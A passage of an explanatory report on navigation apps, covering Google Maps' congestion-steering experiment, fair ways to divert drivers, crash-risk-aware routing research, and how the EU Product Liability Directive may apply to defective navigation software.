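Google could at least have announced that Google Maps would sometimes suggest a slightly slower route to relieve congestion. This would not have spoiled the experiment, because drivers still wouldn't have known which days were test days. Some might have checked the alternative routes more often, but the results would then have shown how well steering works when people know about it.

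The best defence of steering drivers without their consent is that they already accept it from public authorities. A red light holds one car so that others can pass, and signals on some motorway ramps delay joining drivers to keep traffic on the road moving. But unlike the routing penalties Google added to road segments, a red light is visible to everyone and applies the same rule to all drivers at the junction, and residents can complain to an elected council about its timing.

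Cities also know things that Google may not, such as where a school is about to open or which road will soon be dug up. One online commenter worried about trucks on roads that weren't built for them. Bayen told SFGate that city officials could use the findings to improve traffic on a larger scale. If officials were involved, residents of the roads that receive the diverted traffic would have somebody to hold responsible.

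### Small losses and larger total gains

Suppose 10,000 people drive through a city centre each morning. The app diverts 200 of them, who each lose one minute, and the other 9,800 each save six seconds. The diverted drivers lose 200 minutes in total and the others save 980, a net saving of 780 minutes a day. However, each diverted driver loses ten times as much time as each of the others saves.

Small savings sometimes have large effects, so the total of 9,800 six-second savings is meaningful despite the objection that six seconds are worth nothing. If a traffic light repeats its cycle every minute, a driver who arrives six seconds earlier has roughly a one-in-ten chance of catching an earlier green and saving the full minute. Six seconds will occasionally let somebody catch a train, just as a lost minute will occasionally make somebody miss one. It is therefore reasonable to add up the gains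 and losses, since they are of the same kind.

How this total is shared among drivers depends on whom the app diverts. If it picks a different 200 drivers at random each day, a commuter who makes 250 trips a year can expect about five diversions. These cost 5 minutes in total, while the other 245 trips save 24.5, so nearly everyone saves time over the year. If the app always picks the same 200 people, each of them loses more than four hours a year, while the others save 25 minutes each.

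Google's method would tend to divert the same drivers repeatedly, because it selects those whose usual route crosses a targeted segment and who have an alternative that is almost as quick. Whether drivers meet these conditions depends mainly on where they live and work, so a permanent version of the experiment could impose a small daily delay on people in particular neighbourhoods. During the test, Google used ordinary routing on alternate days, which halved any such burden.

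A toll creates the same conflict between total and individual welfare but lets each driver decide whether to give way. In New York, Cook and colleagues found that speeds also rose outside the toll zone. Untolled trips vastly outnumbered tolled ones, so their small individual gains made up most of the total benefit to drivers. A driver in a hurry can pay the toll, whereas an app can't identify which drivers are in a hurry. But a $9 toll deters poor drivers much more than rich ones, while a slower route can delay both by the same amount.

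### Capping each driver's detour

One way to protect individuals is to minimise total travel time without sending any driver on a route much worse than their best one. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues worked out how to do this in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (2002, final version 2005). They give each route a fixed "normal length" and allow only routes whose normal length is within a chosen percentage of the shortest. With a 2% cap and a shortest route of 30 minutes, their method allows routes of up to 30.6 minutes. It then divides traffic among the allowed routes to minimise total travel time.

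The result depends on how the system measures normal length. When Jahn and colleagues used travel times on empty roads, caps below 40% made total travel time in the Berlin district of Neukölln longer than under selfish routing, because too few routes met the cap and traffic crowded onto them. They got much better results when they used the travel times that would arise if everyone drove selfishly. All the routes that selfish drivers use for a trip then have the same normal length and always meet the cap, so the best capped solution is never worse than selfish routing.

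The table shows their results for Neukölln. Its last column compares drivers making the same trip.

| Routing | Total travel time (selfish = 100) | Drivers who lose at least 10% compared with selfish routing | Extra time of the slowest 1% over the fastest driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 100 | none in theory | none in theory |
| 2% cap | 94.1 | 0.3% | over 30% |
| System optimum | 91.4 | 4.6% | over 55% |

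The 2% cap achieved about two thirds of the possible saving in Neukölln and about 60% in Berlin as a whole. In Neukölln, around 80% of drivers spent less time on the road than under selfish routing.

A company using the 2% cap could not honestly promise that nobody would drive more than 2% longer, because the cap applies to travel times under selfish routing, which change once the system moves traffic. About one driver in a hundred still took more than 7% longer than under selfish routing. Jahn and colleagues also assumed that every driver uses the system and follows its advice, and that traffic stays steady.

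The penalty added in Google's method already limits how much worse the recommended route can be. An app could also state the limit in minutes, based on live estimates, and let each driver choose it. A driver might accept two extra minutes on the way to the supermarket but none on the way to the airport.

### Routing that is partly altruistic

When an app scores road segments to choose a route, it can also count the delay a driver causes others but give it less weight than the driver's own time. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016), an MIT-led study, tested this by scoring each road as the driver's own travel time plus a weight, λ, times the delay the driver causes others. Routing is selfish when λ is 0 and reaches the system optimum when λ is 1.

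On Pigou's two roads, the share of drivers who take the short road is 1/(1 + λ). At a λ of 0.1, about 9% of drivers move to the long road and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 55, a third of the possible saving. At 0.2, the average falls to just under 52 minutes, more than half the possible saving. The first drivers to move save the most time overall, because they leave the short road when it is most crowded. Near the optimum, each further diversion adds almost as much time to the diverted driver's trip as it saves everyone else.

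Çolak and colleagues found the same pattern in a small artificial network, where weights of 0.1 and 0.2 achieved about 40% and 60% of the possible saving. They then estimated morning traffic in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto from mobile phone records. Selfish routing accounted for 16% to 28% of the time drivers lost to congestion. The system optimum would have saved the average commuter between 1.1 minutes (in Porto) and 2.6 minutes (in Rio and the Bay Area), or 5 to 8% of the trip.

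In all five cities more drivers gained than lost, and a low weight made both gains and losses smaller. Tens of thousands of vehicles could save ten minutes, but Çolak and colleagues concluded that most drivers would not notice the difference, because ordinary variation in traffic is larger. They assumed every driver follows the scheme, whereas Google changed under 2% of trips, so Google's much smaller gains don't contradict their results.

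The model also predicted longer travel times than an online map service did. Çolak and colleagues suggest that real traffic may already lie between the selfish equilibrium and the optimum. If so, the possible savings are smaller than they calculated.

### Taking turns

If somebody has to take the slow road, drivers could take turns. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three drivers who each need 5 minutes when they choose their routes selfishly. With coordination, two of them need 3 minutes and the third needs 6. If they rotate, each has two fast days and one slow day, for an average of 4 minutes.

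Drivers can sometimes take turns on the slow road within a single trip. Su and colleagues put two copies of Pigou's roads end to end, with half the traffic on each road. If the same half of the drivers takes the slow road both times, their trip takes 120 minutes and everyone else's takes 60. If each driver takes the slow road once, every trip takes 90 minutes. The roads carry the same traffic in both cases, so sharing the slow road equally doesn't increase total travel time.

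Rotations take longer in real cities. In a simulation of Barcelona, Hoffmann and colleagues found that optimal routing would save about 670 hours of driving a day. Half of the rotations evened out within 11 days, but 5% took more than 90 days and the longest took 777. A simpler rule gave the quickest routes each day to the drivers who had lost the most time so far. It worked faster, leaving less than 7% of the initial inequality after ten days. On 80% of the trips, the slowest and fastest routes differed by less than a minute, so the inequality was usually small to begin with.

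For 17.5% of origin-destination pairs in Barcelona, the average trip was slower in the system optimum than under selfish routing. If people making the same trip took turns on the slower routes, they would share that loss equally, but each would still lose time on average. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest requiring that the average trip for every pair be no slower than under selfish routing, but they leave the method for finding such a solution to future work.

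The approach suits commuters better than visitors, who may be diverted on their only trip to the city. It also requires the app to record how much time each driver has given up. Google could avoid this by diverting each eligible driver at random, on one day in five for example. Some drivers would by chance be diverted more often than others, but nobody would be diverted every morning.

### Whether drivers would keep following the app

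Many drivers seem willing to give up a little time when asked. In the survey *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, about 80% accepted a recommended route that took 10% longer, but acceptance fell sharply once the detour passed 30%. Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, ran choice experiments in Amsterdam and Helsinki. In the survey part, they asked people to imagine a 20-minute commute and choose the most extra time they would accept, from none to 8 minutes. The routes served goals such as avoiding school zones or reducing emissions, and people accepted longer detours for any of these goals when they received a reward.

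People may behave differently on the road than they say they would in a survey. Vosough and Roncoli found significant differences between drivers' stated and actual choices. They also describe an American study of real trips in which only about 40% of drivers followed advice to switch routes, whether the difference in travel time was small or large.

Even so, a scheme that needs only a few drivers could probably rely on volunteers. Google's gains came from diverting fewer than 2% of trips. Not every volunteer would have a useful alternative route, so the effect might be smaller at first, but an app could offer a reward where there were too few volunteers. The option of using volunteers weakens the case for steering drivers without telling them.

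Secret steering could also make drivers less safe by damaging their trust in the app. Someone who suspects that a detour is meant to help other people may ignore it and take the obvious road, which is dangerous if the app was routing them around a flood or an evacuation zone. Giving the reason for each detour would avoid this confusion.

Competition is a further problem, because the drivers who gain may use another company's app. In the earlier example with 10,000 drivers, suppose an app has 1,000 users and diverts 200 of them. Those 200 lose a total of 200 minutes, while the other 800 save only 80, so the app's users are worse off as a group. If the app had 6,000 users, the 200 diverted drivers would still lose 200 minutes, but the other 5,800 would save 580. The total time saved equals the total time lost when the app has about 2,200 users, or 22% of the drivers.

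Google is large enough in many cities to pass that test, but a diverted driver could still switch to a rival that always offers the fastest route. Bayen proposed in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) that apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes. He thought this would require the companies to work together. A city could make that cooperation easier by setting the same public limit on detours for every app, so that drivers would gain nothing by switching.

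## Adding crash risk to the choice of route

Google's ten-city experiment moved drivers off congested roads by adding a penalty to those road segments when calculating routes. An app could steer drivers away from dangerous roads in the same way. It would need an estimate of the crash risk on every road segment and a rule for how much time a driver should give up to reduce that risk.

### Estimating the risk on one stretch of road

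The simplest estimate of crash risk on a road segment is the number of crashes divided by the total distance vehicles drove on it. Crash counts alone make busy roads look more dangerous than they are. A highway with 20 crashes in 10 million vehicle-miles has a rate of 2 per million, while a narrow road with one crash in 100,000 vehicle-miles has a rate of 10 per million.

Crashes are so rare that the recorded rate for a quiet street is mostly luck. Suppose a street a fifth of a mile long carries 500 cars a day and has a true rate of 5 crashes per million vehicle-miles. It would average about 0.9 crashes in five years. It has a 40% chance of having none in that time and looking safe, and a 23% chance of having two or more and looking at least twice as dangerous as it is.

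Traffic engineers reduce this noise by blending a road's record with the average for similar roads, a method called empirical Bayes. If similar streets average 5 and this street's record gives 11, giving the average 80% of the weight produces an estimate of 6.2. Skaug and Nojoumian (2026), in *Risk-Aware Navigation Framework for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, recommend this method as an improvement to their system, which uses the raw rates.

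A model can also estimate risk from a road's design and current conditions. *Risk-Aware Planning* (Krumm and Horvitz, 2017) describes one built at Microsoft using 15,401 crashes in Minneapolis over 30 months and traffic counts from 939 roads. One algorithm estimated hourly traffic on roads without counts. Another was trained to distinguish hours when a road segment had a crash from randomly chosen hours without one. It used 29 inputs, including traffic, slope, bends, speed limit, snow depth and the angle of the sun, and was right 78% of the time.

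The training data contained as many hours with crashes as without, which greatly exaggerated how common crashes are. Krumm and Horvitz therefore divided each segment's score by the number of cars using it, then scaled the results so that the predicted number of crashes in the city matched the historical number. The estimated chance of a crash for one car on one segment was at most a few in a million.

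The chance of crashing somewhere on a route is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, where each *p* is the chance on one segment. Because these probabilities are so small, adding them gives almost the same answer, so Dijkstra's algorithm can find the safest route much as it finds the quickest. A route with safer roads can still be riskier overall, for example if each segment is half as dangerous but there are more than twice as many segments.

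### Hard braking as an earlier signal

Google researchers have looked for an event that happens in the same places as crashes but more often. In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) use hard braking, which they define as a car slowing by more than 3 metres per second every second. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour stops in about four and a half seconds.

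A phone's sensors can detect this, but they also react when somebody drops the phone into a cupholder. Dicker (2021) explains in *A smoother ride and a more detailed Map thanks to AI* that Google trained its detection software on ordinary phone data and a smaller, more accurate set from phones connected to a car's display.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared braking data from Android Auto, Google's system for car displays, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, after a statistical model accounted for traffic, segment length, road type, lanes and ramps.

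That association was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model relates crashes to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate. If that is the natural logarithm, as is usual, twice the rate of hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

Google highlights a merge between two freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers brake hard about 70 times as often as on the average Californian freeway and a crash happens about once every six weeks. But a map of ramps would have been a better warning at this merge than the braking data. By the California estimate, a seventyfold increase in hard braking goes with only about 9% more crashes, while the expected crash rate is about 3.5 times as high where there is a ramp.

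The study also doesn't test whether braking predicts later crashes. The braking data are from 2025 and the crashes are from the years before, so the result shows only that both tend to happen in the same places. A proper test would measure braking first and count crashes afterwards, ideally on roads that had recently changed.

An app would also have to compare braking within each type of road. In California, drivers braked hard ten times as often per mile on arterial roads as on controlled-access highways, but crashed only 1.4 times as often. A routing formula that added up braking events would therefore exaggerate the danger of arterial roads compared with highways. *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure* found that the ratio of hard braking to crashes also varies with the time of day.

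### Comparing the fastest route with the safest

The best-known comparison is by Soheil Sohrabi and Dominique Lord at Texas A&M University (2022). They studied routes between Dallas–Fort Worth, Waco, Austin, Houston and Bryan–College Station, a network of more than 29,000 road segments. Their models predicted crash risk from road design, lane width, lighting, traffic, weather and past crashes. They found that taking a route that was 8% quicker could raise crash risk by 23%.

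Reversing that comparison changes the percentages. A driver who gives up the quicker route travels for about 9% longer and reduces the risk by about 19%. *Developing AI-driven Safe Navigation Tool* (Das, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2023) misstates the result as an 8% increase in time for a 23% reduction in risk.

The benefit also depends heavily on the trip. Between Austin and Houston, a route that took 11% longer reduced the daily probability of a crash by only 1%. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so an app that always offered the safest route would often waste people's time. The study didn't separate minor crashes from deadly ones or estimate the risk at intersections.

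Krumm and Horvitz computed the fastest and safest routes for 100 trips in Minneapolis. The fastest routes averaged 13.1 minutes and 8.9 crashes per million trips, while the safest averaged 22.5 minutes and 4.6 crashes. For one trip, they also found a route that took 30 seconds longer than the fastest and reduced the crash risk by 34%, from 13.8 to 9.1 per million trips.

The compromise adds about 1,800 hours of driving for each crash avoided, whereas the safest routes add about 36,000. If an hour is worth $20, that time is worth roughly $35,000 and $730,000 per crash. In the federal estimates that Skaug and Nojoumian use, a crash costs $11,900 if nobody is hurt, $655,000 if somebody is seriously injured and $11.3 million if somebody dies. The compromise could easily be worthwhile, but the safest routes would be worth taking only if the average crash cost more than one with a serious injury.

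The Minneapolis data left out federal highways, so they may exaggerate the conflict between speed and safety. According to Waymo (2026), the rate of fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. Where a freeway is available, it may be both the quickest and the safest route.

Skaug and Nojoumian tested their routing system on 56 busy commutes, using records of 3.3 million crashes in Ohio between 2013 and early 2025. On average, the system reduced its risk score by 22.5% and added 142 seconds to the trip. The typical commute changed much less, with a median reduction of 10.8% for 21 extra seconds.

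These figures are reductions in a risk score, not in the chance of a crash. The system gives each road a percentile relative to others of the same type, then averages the percentiles over the length of the route. Suppose a 10-mile route averages 0.5 and a 15-mile route averages 0.4. Taking the longer route lowers the score by 20%, but multiplying the score by distance gives 5 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so the driver may face more danger overall on the longer route. About 95% of the segments on the map also had no risk estimate of their own, so the system gave them the median for their road type.

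Tarek Sayed and Tarek Ghoul at the University of British Columbia tried to estimate risk in real time, using near-misses that drones had filmed in Athens. This approach could capture dangers that change with the traffic, but few cities have drones filming their roads.

None of these studies sent drivers along the safer routes and counted their crashes. Such a trial would need about 8 million trips on each kind of route to have an 80% chance of detecting the 34% reduction that Krumm and Horvitz predicted for their compromise route. A university couldn't arrange that, but a company whose users drive more than a billion kilometres a day could, if it had access to crash records.

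### A price on risk or a limit on it

Krumm and Horvitz found their compromise route by minimising a weighted sum of time and risk. In the simplest version of this method, the app minimises *T* + *wR*, where *T* is the travel time in minutes, *R* is the number of crashes per million trips, and *w* is the number of minutes worth adding to a trip to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. Alternatively, the app can minimise *T* among the routes whose *R* is within a limit *L*.

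Suppose a driver can take a highway, a valley road or a dangerous ridge road. The weight *w* is 1 and the limit *L* is 10. The table gives each route's travel time, with the weighted score in brackets.

| Route | Crashes per million trips | Normal day | Highway jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge road | 20 | 38 min (58) | 38 min (58) |
| Highway | 4 | 40 min (44) | 70 min (74) |
| Valley road | 6 | 45 min (51) | 65 min (71) |

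On a normal day both formulas choose the highway, although the ridge road is two minutes quicker. In the jam, the weighted formula switches to the ridge road because, compared with the valley road, the 27 minutes saved outweigh the extra risk. The formula with the limit still rules out the ridge road and chooses the valley road. Raising *w* to 2 would also keep the driver off the ridge road that day, but not in a worse jam.

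The weighted formula's choice isn't obviously a mistake. A weight of 1 means that preventing one crash is worth a million minutes of driving, or about $330,000 at $20 an hour. A driver who accepts that price should take the ridge road when it saves 27 minutes. People make similar trade-offs whenever they drive to a distant shop instead of walking to a near one.

A limit can also give absurd answers. A limit of 10 excludes a route with a risk of 10.1 that would save an hour, yet under it a risk of 9.9 counts the same as a risk of 1. Long trips may exceed any fixed limit, so the limit would have to depend on the trip, for example by allowing no more than twice the risk of the safest route. A limit also makes the search harder, because the app can no longer keep just the fastest route to each intersection. A slower, safer route to that point may be the only one that stays within the limit for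 the whole trip.

A limit makes most sense where the risk estimate can't be trusted. An estimate based on past crashes would put the risk at a missing bridge near zero, since hardly anyone drives there. With an accurate estimate of, say, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash, the weighted formula would add 10,000 minutes to the route, and the app would send nobody that way. Once an official report shows that the bridge is gone, closing it is safer than trying to calculate the right penalty.

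Some roads are also unsuitable for a vehicle no matter how much time they save, such as a road under a bridge too low for a lorry. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020) describes a study by Lin and colleagues that attributed 47 of 158 catastrophic incidents involving navigation systems to dangerous routes. Some of those routes were unpaved or narrow, and others had too little headroom.

An app can combine the two approaches by weighing ordinary crash risk against other factors and excluding routes with known hazards. *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) has a similar structure. Its method minimises an objective that includes congestion and emissions, but considers only routes that avoid the areas around current and imminent incidents and keep detours short.

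Biswas, Hashem and Cheema (2021) reverse the constraint in *Safest Nearby Neighbor Queries in Road Networks (Full Version)*, looking for the safest route within a maximum distance. This limit resembles the detour caps proposed for relieving congestion. It is also easier for drivers to set, since most know whether they can spare five minutes but few know what crash probability they would accept.

### Learning preferences from drivers' past routes

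A company can try to infer the weights from the routes people take instead of choosing the weights itself. Google did this with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with the routes and looks for segment costs that would make them the best choices, rather than finding the best route from known costs.

Suppose drivers regularly take a 12-minute main road instead of a 10-minute alley. If the current penalties favour the alley, the algorithm raises the penalty for roads like it and lowers the penalty for roads like the main one. It repeats this over many trips until its predicted routes match the ones people drove as closely as possible. The app can then store the learned penalties and use them in its usual route search.

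Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trained such a model on 110 million trips. Its inputs included predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type, and it could learn a separate adjustment for every road segment. They compared it with a system that used travel time plus penalties engineers had set by hand.

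The new model matched drivers' routes more often, by a relative 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters. For cars worldwide, the share of routes that matched exactly rose from about 43% to 50%, so half of the trips still differed from the model's route.

Routes that more closely match what drivers do aren't necessarily safer. Suppose one road is a minute quicker than another but has a junction where crashes are five times as common. Drivers who don't know about the crashes will take the quicker road, and the preferences learned from their choices will imply that they don't mind the danger. Barnes and colleagues don't list crash rates among their inputs.

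Drivers do respond to dangers they can see. Their preference for wide, well-surfaced roads may partly be a wish for safety, and the model can learn that preference without separating safety from comfort. It can also learn local knowledge. In Nottingham, the map wrongly treated a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed, and the model learned from drivers' trips that the road was usable. It might similarly learn to avoid a missing bridge that local people always drove around.

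The trips came from people who were using Google's navigation at the time, so many were presumably following its advice. If an app had sent a convoy down a desert track, those trips could count as evidence that drivers prefer such tracks. Barnes and colleagues removed noisy and poor routes from the data, but they acknowledge that the model will still learn some preferences that drivers don't have.

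People's choices are more informative when they know the risks. Skaug and Nojoumian cite experiments by Flügel and colleagues in which about 37% of participants always chose the safest option, whatever its other features. Barnes and colleagues suggested adding human expertise to the learned costs, and a crash estimate would be an obvious addition. Google's later braking research measures danger more directly, and Li and colleagues propose using it to recommend safer routes.

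### What the apps offer now

In 2021 Google announced that Google Maps would compare the fastest routes and recommend the one with the lowest chance of hard braking, if arrival times were the same or nearly the same. Google projected that this could eliminate 100 million hard-braking events a year. If drivers everywhere brake hard as often as Californians do, about 0.003 to 0.03 times a mile depending on the road, Google Maps users brake hard roughly 0.7 to 7 billion times a year. Eliminating 100 million would then be a reduction of roughly 1.5% to 15%.

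The rule uses safety only to choose between routes that take nearly the same time. In the ridge road example, an app that allowed a two-minute difference would choose the highway on a normal day. In the jam, no other route would come close to the ridge road's 38 minutes, so the app would recommend the ridge road. The rule adds very little time to trips, but it doesn't protect drivers when a dangerous road saves a lot of time.

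Waze has a setting for avoiding difficult intersections, such as those that require a turn across a busy road without traffic lights. Engadget's *Waze will help you avoid difficult intersections* (2016) reported that the setting began in Los Angeles and was meant to reduce the number of these intersections, not eliminate them. According to Waze's *Avoid difficult intersections*, drivers can now choose between "Always" and "Never". Even so, a route could presumably still include such an intersection if avoiding it required a long enough detour. Waze's *Avoid unpaved roads* describes a separate setting for avoiding all unpaved roads or only long ones, but Waze may still use an unpaved road when a driver has chosen to avoid them.

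Other features warn drivers without changing the route, like the flood warnings in Google Maps. In India, Ramani announced alerts for accident-prone areas in 2025. Rediff's *'Gemini Will Proactively Analyse, Summarise Maps'* reports that the alerts use sound and a visual message so that drivers can slow down in time. Gangwar (2026), in *New Google Maps update could save you from a stop sign violation*, describes an Android Auto display that shows traffic lights and stop signs at upcoming turns. Such warnings may prevent more crashes than rerouting, because they also help people who have to use the dangerous road.

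### Moved risk and flawed records

Sending cars away from a dangerous road can make the alternative more dangerous, because more traffic there means more chances of a collision, including for people walking or cycling. Krumm and Horvitz wrote that somebody would have to monitor such effects if a large service recommended safer routes. Skaug and Nojoumian suggest recalculating the risks after drivers have changed their routes and repeating this until the recommendations stop changing, though their system treats each road's risk as fixed.

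Residential streets could still benefit from a well-designed system. If surface streets have a higher fatal crash rate than freeways, a penalty for crash risk should discourage drivers from leaving the freeway to save a minute. But this works only if the risk scores reflect that difference. Skaug and Nojoumian rank roads only within their own type, so the typical motorway in their data has a risk score of 0.56 and the typical residential street 0.48. Their system could therefore send some cars onto residential streets.

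Crash records also contain errors. Skaug and Nojoumian cite an audit in which almost 27% of police reports gave the wrong location for the crash, sometimes a parallel road. They also cite a Wisconsin study in which about two thirds of the injuries that police had recorded as serious turned out to be less severe, with large differences between police agencies. A district whose officers overstate injuries could look more dangerous than a neighbouring district with the same crashes.

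Weighting crashes by severity also amplifies the noise. Under the federal cost figures, one fatal crash counts as much as about 950 crashes in which nobody is hurt, so a single death could make a quiet lane look worse than a junction with a minor collision every week for ten years. Ignoring severity would be wrong, though, because people care much more about dying than about minor damage to a car. This makes it especially important to blend each road's record with those of similar roads.

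Crime is a more troubling measure of road safety. About a quarter of the safe-route studies that Das and colleagues reviewed concerned crime, and Biswas and colleagues want travellers to avoid roads with many robberies. Android Authority has called for crime warnings in Google Maps, partly because of the attacks on tourists in Cape Town.

A high crash rate is usually caused by something a city can fix, such as a badly designed junction. A crime score, by contrast, labels the people who live nearby, and it depends on where police patrol and which victims report offences. If an app steers drivers away from a whole district, local shops may lose customers whether or not the label is fair. A warning about a recent attack on a particular road is easier to justify than a permanent score for a neighbourhood.

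### Whether drivers would accept a slower route

A single driver would hardly notice the benefit of a safer route. A driver who took the compromise route in Minneapolis 500 times a year would drive about four extra hours a year and avoid one crash every 425 years on average. Skaug and Nojoumian also point out that most drivers think they are less likely to crash than the average driver. Many may therefore turn down the slower route even if they would choose safety in a survey.

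Sohrabi argues that drivers shouldn't be the only ones who decide which route to take, because a crash can also hurt other road users. Part of the risk is therefore an externality, and an app that left the choice to its users would give too little weight to safety. That is a good reason to make a modestly safer route the default and show how much time it adds, but not to hide the faster route, since the driver may have an urgent reason to take it and the risk estimate may be wrong.

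## European law on road data and defective navigation software

In North Carolina, Alicia Paxson has to prove that Google was careless. From 9 December 2026, a family in the European Union that sues over a similar death may have to prove only that the app was defective and that the defect caused the accident. To prevent bad routes, EU regulations also require road authorities to share traffic data, and a French law restricts how apps use minor roads.

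### Liability without proof of carelessness

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets the new liability rules. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for the damage their defective products cause, however careful they were. Software now counts as a product. The full text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. According to one recital, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

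This settles whether software is a product, which lawyers used to dispute, as *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes. A free app also counts as a product if a company supplies it in the course of business. Open-source software that volunteers develop outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds their code into its own app is liable for faults in that code.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or than the law requires. Courts ask what the public can expect, not what the victim expected. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a notice that real conditions may differ from the map would give a company little protection. The existence of a better product isn't enough to prove a defect, so a rival map that showed the missing bridge would help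 a family's case but wouldn't decide it.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data, and damage to property unless its owner uses it only for work. It would cover a family car wrecked on a desert track, but not a company's delivery van. According to Januschewsky, the new rules also remove a €500 deductible for property damage.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as unexpected tolls, or lost time, noise or a blocked driveway. It therefore does not help most residents of a street full of diverted traffic, or a driver whom an app delays to benefit others. A pedestrian injured by a diverted car could claim, because anyone harmed by a defect can, but would have to show that the app was defective and not just that it had sent the car that way.

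### Traffic data, maps and information

One sentence in the recitals could help a navigation company: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". Product liability therefore doesn't apply to the content of an e-book, for example. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had printed a column on herbal remedies that advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

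A company could similarly argue that its software worked and only the map was wrong. It could say that the program found the quickest route through the roads in its database, and that the existence of a bridge is information.

Another recital supports the opposite view. It gives "the continuous supply of traffic data in a navigation system" as one example of a related service, meaning a digital service that a product needs in order to perform one of its functions. The directive treats such a service as a component of the product if the manufacturer controls it, which includes agreeing to let another company supply it. A carmaker that built another company's traffic service into its dashboard would therefore be liable if bad data made the navigation system unsafe, and the data supplier could be liable too.

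A live feed of road closures fits the recital exactly, but a court might classify a stored map's permanent record of a bridge as information. That distinction would produce odd results, because a company would be liable if it received a closure and then lost it through a fault in the feed, but might not be if it had never recorded the closure.

The family seems to have the better argument. A newspaper reader has to decide what to do with the advice, but a navigation app turns its data into an instruction for one driver at one junction. American courts made a similar distinction when they treated flight charts, but not a mushroom guide, as products. The exclusion would more plausibly cover an app that only displayed a map and left drivers to choose their own route.

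The directive also excludes internet access services, since a manufacturer can't control them. But a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can still be defective. For example, an app might be defective if it loses its signal during an evacuation and goes back to a stored map that shows no closures, without warning the driver.

### Defects that appear after release

A map can be correct when a company releases it and become wrong later, when a bridge collapses. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, a related service or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, as long as the manufacturer still controls the product. A manufacturer that can send updates counts as having control, and navigation companies send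 them constantly.

The directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm that results from not supplying updates, though it doesn't oblige anyone to supply them. The recital on missing updates mainly concerns security holes, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover map corrections. The family could reply that the map data are part of a related service, for which the defence is also unavailable.

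### Which apps the new rules cover

The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. The 1985 directive still covers products put on the market before 9 December, so without the correction neither directive would have covered a product released on that day.

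The cut-off date makes it unclear which rules cover apps already on people's phones, such as Google Maps and Waze. An update brings an old product under the new rules only if the update is a "substantial modification". Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, this means roughly that the update changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and also changes or increases the danger. Routine updates don't meet that test. Google could therefore argue that the 1985 rules still apply to Google Maps, which would revive the dispute about whether software is a product. A family could answer that a copy downloaded after the cut-off date is a new product.

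The time limit on claims supports the family. Under both directives, most claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, and under the newer directive routine updates don't restart that period. If an app released in 2010 were still the same product today, nobody could have brought a product liability claim over it since 2020, even though its maker changes it every few weeks. Courts will probably look for an interpretation that avoids this result.

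### Which countries have passed the law

The directive takes effect through national laws, which every member state was supposed to have in place by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve countries had drafts, and France had set up a working group. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

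Germany's parliament had scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Januschewsky reports that it passed the law that day and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. Other countries with drafts, such as the Netherlands and Slovakia, may have enacted them since the August survey.

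If a country misses the deadline, a family generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The country's courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed, and the family might have a claim against the state for the delay.

### A driver killed on a bridge reported two years earlier

Suppose a company launches a navigation app in the EU in January 2027. In March a flood destroys a bridge on a country road, and in April a resident reports it through the app. The company sends an automatic thank-you message and changes nothing. In April 2029 a driver following the app's directions at night drives over the edge and dies. No court has applied the directive to a case like this, so the following analysis is only an interpretation of its text.

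The family would have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone at the company had read the report or acted unreasonably.

The two years would still matter, because they affect what the public can expect. People can probably expect a map to show a bridge collapse that a resident reported two years earlier, but they can't expect it to show one that happened ten minutes ago. A court would therefore ask some of the same questions as a North Carolina jury, such as how easily the company could have checked the report. But the company couldn't defend itself by showing that its staff had followed a sensible procedure if the map was still less safe than the public could expect.

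#### Getting the evidence

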